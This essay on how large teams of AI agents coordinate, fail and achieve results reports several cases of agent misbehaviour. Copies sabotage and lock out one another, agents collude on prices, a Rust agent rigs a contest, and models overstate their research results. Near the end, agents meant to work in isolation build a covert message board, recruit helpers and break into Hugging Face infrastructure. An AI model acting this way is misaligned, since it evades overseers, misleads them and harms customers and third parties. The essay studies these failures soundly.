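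Mixing models also has practical drawbacks. The developer must obtain and run several models, some of which may be weaker than the best one. Agents running different models can't combine what they learn by directly averaging their weights, and a skill file that helps one model may not help another.

**Separate fine-tuning**, the approach Trammell has in mind, would start all copies from the same model and then give each group its own training. Its effect on variety in large teams is still mostly conjecture. The experiments on merging suggest that specialists can become harder to combine the longer they train separately. A developer could instead let groups of copies learn apart and then exchange results as text or code, much as Derex and Boyd's pairs did. The copies would then lose some of the ease of sharing that made them attractive.

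Giving copies **different contexts** requires no new training. One copy could read the case for a theory while another reads the evidence against it, or each could start from a different failed attempt. This might add more variety than assigning roles does, because the copies would have different information as well as different instructions. Begin, Yang and their colleagues gave all the agents in a team the same question, so their results may understate what copies with different information can contribute. The copies would still interpret what they read in similar ways, and they would need to work separately long enough to reach different conclusions.

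## How AI teams fail to coordinate

Agents with useful differences of opinion still have to fit their work together. A *coordination failure* is a loss caused by how members act together, even though each could do its own part. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study of groups of agents running the company's Claude models, gives examples of three common kinds.

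Agents on a team may duplicate or undo one another's work. When Anthropic asked a group of agents each to create something impressive, over half built a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar problems.

A mistake can also spread because other agents accept it. In another experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The lies eventually contradicted the honest reports, so the agent could have worked out which scout to distrust. At higher rates of lying, accuracy fell to 62 percent for the Claude Sonnet models but stayed near 85 percent for the newer Mythos 5.

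Members of a team may also pursue different aims. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies sabotaged one another, and in many runs one locked the others out. Dividing the work more carefully could have prevented the duplicated compilers, but these agents needed a way to settle a conflict.

### Counting the failures

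According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the first large-scale study of such failures was *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri, Melissa Pan and colleagues. They identified 14 types of failure by closely studying 150 transcripts, then had a language model label more than 1,600 transcripts from seven systems.

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
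|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), ignoring the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking of results | 23.5% | Wrong checks (9.1%), missing or incomplete checks (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

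In one case, a team of AI agents accepted a chess program because its code compiled, but no agent checked whether it followed the rules of chess.

Many of these failures have little to do with coordination. Four types that can also occur when an agent works alone account for 53 percent of the total: repeating a step, not recognizing when to stop, ignoring a requirement, and acting against its own reasoning. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input together account for less than 3 percent. Conflicting aims hardly appear, probably because each team had a single task from a single designer.

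The causes are also less separate than the percentages suggest. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification that allows several labels for one failure, because the causes often interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* adds that a developer can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failure types the system is most likely to show.

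### A coordinating group against independent agents

Anthropic compared two ways of searching 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. In the first, 45 agents with identical instructions shared a forum, chose where to look and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid. In the second, independent agents each searched an assigned section of the code.

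With the model Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 102,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But the independent agents were restricted to the core directories, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside them. When Anthropic counted only flaws in those directories, the two methods seemed comparable in tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search elsewhere, which a developer could also give to independent agents.

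Anthropic calls the group and the independent agents largely complementary because they found only 12 of the same flaws. But those 12 were more than half of what the independent agents found, so the independent agents added just nine to the group's total. The group's agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that specialised, coordinating groups will eventually beat uncoordinated search, which is plausible but goes beyond this result.

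Searching for flaws is a forgiving task for a group because an agent that misses one does not spoil the others' work. Building a large program together is harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating a text-based fantasy game, and measured their coordination in two ways.

The first measure was the share of *pull requests*, or proposed changes to the shared code, that the group merged. A proposed change takes effect only when somebody merges it. The second was *code sharing*, the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote, weighted by how much of each file the agent wrote itself. If an agent wrote 80 percent of one file and 20 percent of another, and other agents wrote the rest, its score is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. An agent that works only on files no other agent has written in scores zero.

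Among the older models, a group of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and a group of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980. Both groups merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, but only because each agent kept mainly to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents shared a lot of code and still merged most of their changes.

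Keeping to separate files reduces the number of colleagues each agent has to deal with, so it is not necessarily a failure. The measures also leave out the quality of the game. Sonnet 5's teamwork was better, but every group's game was bad, with a confusing interface and a pace that no human player could follow.

### When every copy makes the same choice

Agents running the same model can get in one another's way even when they don't communicate. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave their separate copies of the code the same name. When agents had to share a system that could run only a limited number of jobs, they sent it automatic requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. When all the copies check this often, the system stops working for everyone, though a single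 agent doing so would only be a nuisance.

These agents behaved alike because they had the same weights and similar contexts, which is another case of correlated errors. *Conformity* instead means changing a choice to match what others have chosen. It can make a group agree even when its members started out divided.

The largest demonstration is in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, *Science Advances*, 2026). Groups of up to 1,000 agents started evenly split between two meaningless options, such as the letters "k" and "z". At each step, one agent saw every other agent's current choice and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and were neither told to agree nor rewarded for it.

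For nearly all of the ten models tested, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed the formula

*P* = ½(1 + tanh(β*m*)).

Here *m* is the share of agents who support the first option minus the share who support the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The *majority force*, β, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. It is unrelated to the β in Henrich's equation.

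Suppose 60 percent of a group support the first option, so that *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that option 55 percent of the time, and the majority shrinks. If β is 1, the next agent chooses it about 60 percent of the time, and the majority stays about the same size. If β is 3, the probability is 77 percent, and the majority grows with each round.

Complete agreement takes a stronger force in larger groups, because more members might stray. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that a group of *N* agents needs a force of about ½ ln *N*, or 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, the force (β) also fell as the group grew. The largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

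All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may have higher limits. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) argues that the limits arise because agents struggle to spot a slim majority in a long list of names. If so, showing agents a running total might raise the limit considerably. De Marzo and colleagues, however, found that models did simple counting tasks about as well as the list grew longer.

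They compare the limits with the 150 to 300 people who can form a stable group without formal institutions. The comparison is loose, because people in such groups have to maintain relationships, while the agents only had to read a list and pick a letter. In *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study does not show "that agents can already work together on complex tasks".

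### When agreement helps and when it locks in an error

Spontaneous agreement is useful when several options are equally good and everyone only needs to choose the same one. A thousand programmers need a common format for dates, and almost any sensible format will do. Agents can reach agreement without seeing the whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, found that agents who met only in pairs could settle on a shared name.

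Conformity becomes harmful when the majority has chosen a worse option. ScienceAlert gives the example of agents that keep using an inefficient piece of code because it is already common in the project. Each new use makes the code more common, which makes the next agent more likely to use it.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the formula to options that agents do not regard as equal:

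*P* = ½(1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))),

where *h* is the agents' own bias towards the first option. Suppose β is 2 and *h* is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses the first option 60 percent of the time. If all the others have chosen the second, the agent chooses the first less than 3 percent of the time. A group that starts out united behind the second option will therefore tend to stay there, with more than 95 percent support, although its members lean the other way. With β at 2, the bias would have to exceed about 0.27 to pull the group out reliably.

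The experiments covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions on topics such as energy and social policy. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, over 60 percent of the pairs could trap a group in this way. The paper calls such a group "misaligned", meaning only that it holds a position it would not have reached from an even start. That position is not necessarily worse by human standards.

Outsiders can also trap a group in a new opinion. When De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues added 35 agents with fixed opinions to a group of 50, the group adopted a new opinion and kept it even after the researchers removed them. On renewable energy, where the group members' own bias was much stronger, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers warn about "small numbers" of hostile agents, but 35 is large relative to a group of 50.

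In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, people chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and some of them could see how often others had downloaded each one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 13 language models. Each agent picked four of 48 titles, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. For each model, one group chose without any information about others, and 16 groups could see how many recommendations each song had received.

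In eight of those 16 groups, the most popular songs also appeared at the top of the list. For all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents in these groups predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents choosing independently did. People were also open to influence, but in 15 of 16 groups their later choices moved back towards the better-liked songs. The AI groups did not consistently correct themselves in this way.

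More capable models followed the crowd less. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people when the list was sorted by popularity. Hashemi and colleagues point out that their agents read lyrics while the people listened to music, so some of the difference may come from the task. The experiment is better evidence that agents can get stuck than that they do so more easily than people.

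A group's size can change which option it settles on. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, had agents choose between two words and rewarded pairs that matched. Interaction sometimes strengthened the agents' original preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For one pair of words, groups running a Llama model reversed their preference only if they had at least six members. In some other cases, outcomes did not become fully predictable until a group had about 10,000 members. A developer who tests one agent or a small team could therefore be wrong about how thousands of agents will behave.

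### Can copies avoid conflict by sharing goals?

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that copies of an AI could avoid many of the conflicts that hold back human organisations. Employees have careers, families and rivalries, so companies spend a lot on supervision, incentives and contracts. He imagines a "copy clan" of nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would need much less of this.

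A simple example shows why a common goal matters. Suppose two agents can each do a favour that lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's by three. An agent that cares only about its own score will refuse. If both agents care about their combined score, they will do the favours without a contract or a supervisor, because each favour adds two points to the total.

The researcher Carl Shulman applied similar reasoning to whole brain emulations, which he thought might form "superorganisms" whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, the economist Robin Hanson summarises the general argument: coordination can bring huge gains, shared values make it easier, and giving members the same values takes little effort. The last step may be the weakest. One objection in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper* is that a large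 mind's values may be hard to separate from its other parts. If they are, copies that learn different things may come to want different things. One reply is that a large organism can tolerate a few rebels as long as they are too weak to threaten it.

Instructions are a more immediate source of conflict among current models. Agents given the same instruction can have different goals, because "maximise your own profit" refers to a different profit for each agent. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating, the agents all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Rewards can divide copies in the same way, as they did when Jha and colleagues' agents each pursued their own score.

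The three agents with different programming languages had the same weights and did not know at first that the others existed. With every model Anthropic tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. Across 120 runs per model, the conflict ended in a truce in 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5, while in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 it ended by force or not at all. More capable models did not always show more restraint, since Mythos-class agents often locked the others out before making peace.

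Some of the Mythos 5 agents settled the matter peacefully by holding a contest to see which language performed best, but the losers had to abandon what their users had asked for. In one sense, the experiment is consistent with Bostrom's claim, because he assumes a common goal and these agents did not have one. But it shows that having the same weights is not enough for agents to coordinate. A developer running its own team can give every agent the same objective, while agents working for different customers will often have conflicting objectives.

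Agents with the same goal may still have different information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85 percent of the time, and groups running the other models 17 to 36 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

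These agents failed, even though they had no conflict of interest, because individual agents did not mention facts that only they knew, or did not insist on them once the others seemed to agree. People make the same mistake in similar experiments. Giving one agent all the facts solves the problem for a group of four, but no single context could hold everything a team of thousands has found out.

Anthropic notes that making agents more sceptical would protect them from lying scouts but make them less willing to believe a lone colleague with decisive evidence. But Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so better judgement about whom to trust can help with both problems at once.

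### Roles, review, markets and law

Researchers have tried some of the ways human organisations manage these problems on AI teams. Assigning **roles**, which should reduce duplication, made little difference in Anthropic's fantasy games. Groups told which teams to form and groups with a CEO who assigned the work did not do noticeably better than groups told only to cooperate. Roles may work better when they develop from experience, as they did when training made the teams in *Avalon-M1* more hierarchical. *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence* also reports a division of labour that nobody had assigned, in which agents tended to catch the errors that matched their expertise.

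**Review** has more support. Kim and colleagues found that errors caused less extra work when an orchestrator combined the results than when nobody checked them. But review has to be done well to help, and nearly a quarter of the failures Cemri and colleagues counted involved stopping too early or checking badly. Debate can make results worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites research in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views. Anthropic's search for security flaws used peer review and a final judge, but had no comparison group without them, so it is hard to know how much they helped.

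**Markets** can coordinate people who share neither goals nor information, and Genewein and colleagues expect loosely integrated AI economies to coordinate through prices too. Anthropic tested a small market in which three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same amount, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. Both kinds of coordination came at customers' expense. A market of near-identical agents may need rules against collusion even more than a human market does.

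Agents have hardly any equivalent of law or reputation. Anthropic observes that they enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. For the overloaded job system, it suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. The contests that Mythos 5 agents organised are perhaps the closest thing to a legal procedure in these experiments, but agents could manipulate them. For example, the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral and that Rust would probably win.

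Enforcement is easiest when one organisation controls all the agents, because it can set their permissions and shut down any that break the rules. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) treats agents "under singular governance" as a separate case. When agents belong to different owners, nobody has that authority over all of them unless the owners agree to create it or the law provides it.

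## What large teams of AI agents have achieved

Despite these failures, teams of AI agents have done impressive work, including solving a famous problem in mathematics. Whether teamwork made the difference depends on what one agent could have done with the same resources. Suppose three models each try every problem ten times, and together they solve more problems than the best of them solves in one try. The team had 30 attempts at each problem to the single model's one, so the extra attempts may explain the whole difference. In a fair test, the best model gets as much computation as the whole team.

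### Teams against their best member

*Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a team of three older models: o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3. Stronger models would have scored so highly on some of the benchmarks that teamwork could have added little.

The team used 15 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, to learn how to organise itself. After each attempt, o3-mini read the transcripts and proposed changes to who took part in each phase of the discussion, what roles they had and how they combined their work. The researchers kept the ten strategies that together solved the most training problems, then made no further changes. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes found cases the other two models missed but also made mistakes, so in one strategy the other two checked its disputed reasoning in a discussion it did not join.

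On each new problem, the team used every strategy to write a candidate solution, and o3-mini chose among them. These are the average scores on five benchmarks in mathematics and physics:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The strongest member alone | 48.8% |
| Three copies of o3-mini, using the team's strategies | 56.0% |
| One o3-mini playing every role in turn, with about the team's total computation | 58.7% |
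| A perfect choice among the three members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| The self-organising team | 66.7% |

The team scored 17.9 points higher than its strongest member. A single model given about as much computation as the team scored 9.9 points higher than that member, which leaves 8 points attributable to the team itself. On HMMT, the competition with the lowest scores, the team and the single model tied at 39.4 percent.

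Three copies of o3-mini did slightly worse than one o3-mini playing all the roles, which is discouraging for the idea of a superintelligence made from instances of one model. The mixed team's advantage seems to have come from combining different models. However, the copies had to use strategies that suited the mixed team, including some that relied on DeepSeek's tendencies, and they might have done better with strategies of their own.

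The team also scored higher than it would have by always picking the best of its members' separate answers, so it solved some problems that every member had got wrong alone. On one HMMT problem, where none of the three models started with the right answer, o3-mini found the central idea but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the correction. But this comparison favours the team, which wrote about ten candidate solutions after a lot of discussion, while the best separate answer was picked from only three. With more attempts, one of the members might have solved some of these problems alone. The comparison at equal computation is therefore better evidence that teamwork helped.

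### Why recognising a right answer matters

Pappu and colleagues trained another team, made up of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1, on science questions. It averaged 72.8 percent on three benchmarks of knowledge and logic, only slightly more than the 72.1 percent Gemini averaged when it played every role itself. At least one of the team's candidate solutions was right on 87.9 percent of the problems, so the team lost 15 points by choosing the wrong candidate. The mathematics team lost only 8.5 points this way.

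Organisational psychologists use the term *demonstrability* for how well a group can tell correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. To measure it, Pappu and colleagues showed ten other models a right and a wrong solution to the same problem and asked them to pick the right one. Across eight benchmarks, teams tended to gain more over their best member where these models picked correctly more often, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

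A likely reason is that a correct step helps a team only if the other members accept it. If one agent notices that a count is wrong and the others can verify this, they can all continue from the corrected number. If they can't verify it, they may accept a mistake that seems more plausible, and with more discussion they can persuade the agent that was right to change its mind.

The correlation comes from only eight benchmarks, and it may partly reflect differences between teams, since one team worked on the mathematics and physics benchmarks and another worked on the other three. Pappu and colleagues also have not tested whether making reasoning easier to check would improve a team's results. Still, their explanation fits the earlier calculation, in which a slightly unreliable checker made thousands of extra attempts almost useless.

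### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that, under these equations, a smooth force acting on a fluid that starts at rest can produce a *singularity*, meaning that the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smoothly moving fluid could develop one. The question was one of the six Millennium Prize Problems still open, each with a $1 million prize, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

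OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1, the company set a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could communicate. Some groups tried to prove that the fluid's motion always stays smooth, and others that it can break down.

Another group, of nearly 100 agents, worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a version of the problem without viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. When it found a singularity, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used its coding agent Codex to collect their most useful insights and pass them on. This resembles the occasional contact between pairs that helped people develop better remedies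 in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. The winning group sent an average of at most 270 messages for each of its 10,000 places, since the total may include messages from other groups that worked on the problem.

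A group of 10,000 agents has about 50 million possible pairs. Even if each of the 2.7 million messages had gone to a different pair, fewer than 6 percent of the pairs would have been in direct contact. The agents produced about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of their effort went into something other than talking to each other. However, a message posted to the whole group could have had thousands of readers.

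Using many agents clearly made the work faster. At 35 tokens per second, one agent would need about 118 years to write 130 billion tokens. Having enough agents to pursue both possible answers at once also helped, because nobody knew beforehand which was true.

It is much less clear that the proof needed 10,000 agents. OpenAI describes the new model as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra, and the company switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. The Euler result, which led the company to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, came from a group about a hundredth as large. Without a single-agent attempt for comparison, the proof is consistent with Naam's view that extra agents mainly save time.

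The computation was expensive, but a large company could afford it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that.

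According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had acted after hearing about his related work. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before publication, but it credits Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge with solving a different version of the Euler problem first.

### Two formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Anthropic has since twice used teams of agents to *formalize* the theorem, which means writing a proof that a computer can check completely.

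In August 2026, dozens of agents did this in 11 days. Anthropic says several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026).

The agents succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Tianyi Peng and colleagues had developed at Columbia University. The platform keeps a graph that links each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it. An agent can look up which statements are ready for work, then prove one or split it further. It can also search descriptions of existing theorems before starting something new.

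Prove2Me keeps statements and proofs in separate files, so many agents can work without editing the same one. Keeping them separate also helps because, in formal mathematics, an agent can use a statement in its own proof before anyone has proved that statement, provided that somebody eventually does. Agents can then work at the same time on steps that a textbook would present in sequence.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof used 29,500 of them. Peng occasionally told the agents what to work on next, but otherwise they worked largely on their own.

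Three months later, Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Martin explains that the lead agent split the problem into parts and assigned them, while all the agents used a general-purpose database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. Each agent also had its own virtual machine. In earlier trials with about 100 agents on one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

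The two successful runs differed in almost every way that might matter:

| | August run | 1,000-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, with occasional human direction | General database, with a lead agent |

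Anthropic also gave the 1,000 agents a head start. They received a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the overall proof strategy and 47 lemmas that the August team had already proved.

The 1,000-agent run was about nine times as fast as the August run. It used a third as many tokens, and its agents together wrote about three times as many tokens per hour (about 70 million, compared with 23 million in August).

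The most direct benefit of a bigger team is that it can write more tokens per hour. If "dozens" means about 50, the team became 20 times as large but wrote only three times as fast. Some of that gain may have come from a faster model, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a speed increase of up to 30 percent over the previous version. The 1,000 agents averaged about 19 tokens per second each, so they may have spent a lot of time waiting for Lean to check their work or for the lead to assign them work.

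The saving in tokens is harder to explain. A better model may have found shorter proofs, the 47 lemmas saved some work, and the agents had a list of statements to aim for. Better coordination may have helped too. The comparison therefore doesn't give a useful estimate of how much the extra agents contributed. To get one, Anthropic would need to vary only the number of agents and keep the model, tools and starting material the same.

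Formalizing a theorem is also easier than discovering a proof. The agents in the August run followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they knew which intermediate results would lead to the theorem. TNW's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calls verification "the easier half". The two runs show that agents can divide an enormous project and complete it quickly, but Wiles had already done the most creative part.

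### Larger proofs and smaller teams

An even larger formalization used only dozens of agents. Mathematicians use *groups* to describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The proof that the known list of these building blocks is complete runs to roughly 15,000 pages, and about 100 mathematicians contributed to it. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed AI agents that formalized the proof in 24 days. The formalized proof has 43.1 million lines, more than three times as many as the August proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

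The agents started from a detailed plan, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports that the work consisted of 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The project went slightly beyond verification. It found 34 noteworthy places where the formal proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem and required a new theorem to repair. Huxiu reports that Axiom worked on the repair with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two of the experts behind the original classification. The agents helped find a real gap in the literature, but people directed and advised them, so it is difficult to credit the AI team alone.

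Software development can also suit small teams of agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can follow. The agents used nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 of computation. Their 100,000-line compiler can build the core of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

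That is a much larger program than one agent could keep in its context, but a single agent might still have written it by going through the same 2,000 sessions one after another, leaving notes and code for the next session. At best, 16 agents would finish 16 times as fast. The project is good evidence that agents can build on stored work, but weaker evidence that they need to work as a team.

### A team that nobody planned

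One of the largest known examples of cooperation among agents happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks that they were supposed to do in isolation. Pappu and colleagues describe how the agents turned a shared repository for software packages into a message board, where they exchanged discoveries, made rules for communicating and assigned work to one another. About 1,200 agents took part, and hundreds became involved in breaking into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

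One agent issued hundreds of assignments and appointed recruiters to find agents that would risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. This gives some support to Bostrom's idea that copies of an AI might make sacrifices for a common goal, although an agent can agree to cooperate for many reasons. Anthropic's three copies, by contrast, sabotaged one another over a choice of programming language.

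The incident shows that nominally separating agents is not enough to prevent them from forming a team. It is unclear how much of the break-in required a group, since a few capable agents might have managed it alone.

### Many problems, one prompt each

AI can also produce new mathematics without a large, carefully managed team. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after the release because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

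The model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems with little human guidance. The model's quality seems the best explanation, because an ordinary model would not solve hundreds of open problems however well someone organised its copies. But a single prompt can start several attempts that the user doesn't see, so the release isn't a pure test of what one instance can do.

Running many instances also helped in a simpler way, because OpenAI could try all 4,000 problems without knowing in advance which ones the model could solve. That is mostly a gain in throughput. But to a mathematician stuck on one of the 372 problems, it makes little difference whether the answer came from a team or from one instance among thousands.

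A result like this also makes the Navier–Stokes proof harder to interpret. If individual instances can already solve open problems, a team's success on a more famous problem may be due more to how capable each instance is than to how many there are. A few dozen instances of the same model might have been enough.

### A test of AI research

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports less impressive results. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI that matched a recent human method they had not seen. The models ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

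This did not test a large team, so it doesn't show that 10,000 agents would have failed. But extra copies would have added little if they all had the same blind spot.

The overstated reports would be a particular problem for a team. An agent that reads about a colleague's promising method has to rerun the experiment to check it. If it builds on the method without checking, it may waste days of computation on an improvement that never existed. Unlike a mathematical proof, a training method can also work once by luck, or work on a small model and fail on a larger one.

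The models in this test are older than the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and their successors may soon do much better. But training a model produces a score, so a good method is not hard to recognise in principle, and the agents still fell far short. This suggests that coming up with good ideas is a separate problem from recognising them easily.

### Why formal mathematics suits large teams

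Lean removes several difficulties that usually hold teams back. An agent doesn't need to trust another agent or read the whole proof to accept a checked lemma from it. A mistake fails the check even if every copy of the model makes it, and a proved lemma doesn't go out of date. These advantages help a team divide its work and keep errors from spreading, but most of them would disappear if the agents were writing a history book.

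Checking is also faster than most experiments, so a team can check each step before starting the next, as in the earlier 20-step example.

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If somebody defines a term wrongly, the agents may produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Anthropic therefore compared its statement of Fermat's Last Theorem with the one in Mathlib, the main public library of formal mathematics. Comparing one famous theorem is easy, but an original theory might contain hundreds of new definitions that people would have to read and understand.

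Lean also can't determine which lemmas are worth proving. The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem and on finite simple groups could take most of their intermediate goals from published proofs, but the Navier–Stokes agents had to find their own. GPT-6 Astra formalized the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean only after those agents had reached it, so they must have judged many of their ideas without a complete formal check. This makes their result more relevant to ordinary research than the other formal proofs are.

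It is still a favourable case, because confirming the agents' proof took only 17 hours, while testing a new drug can take years.
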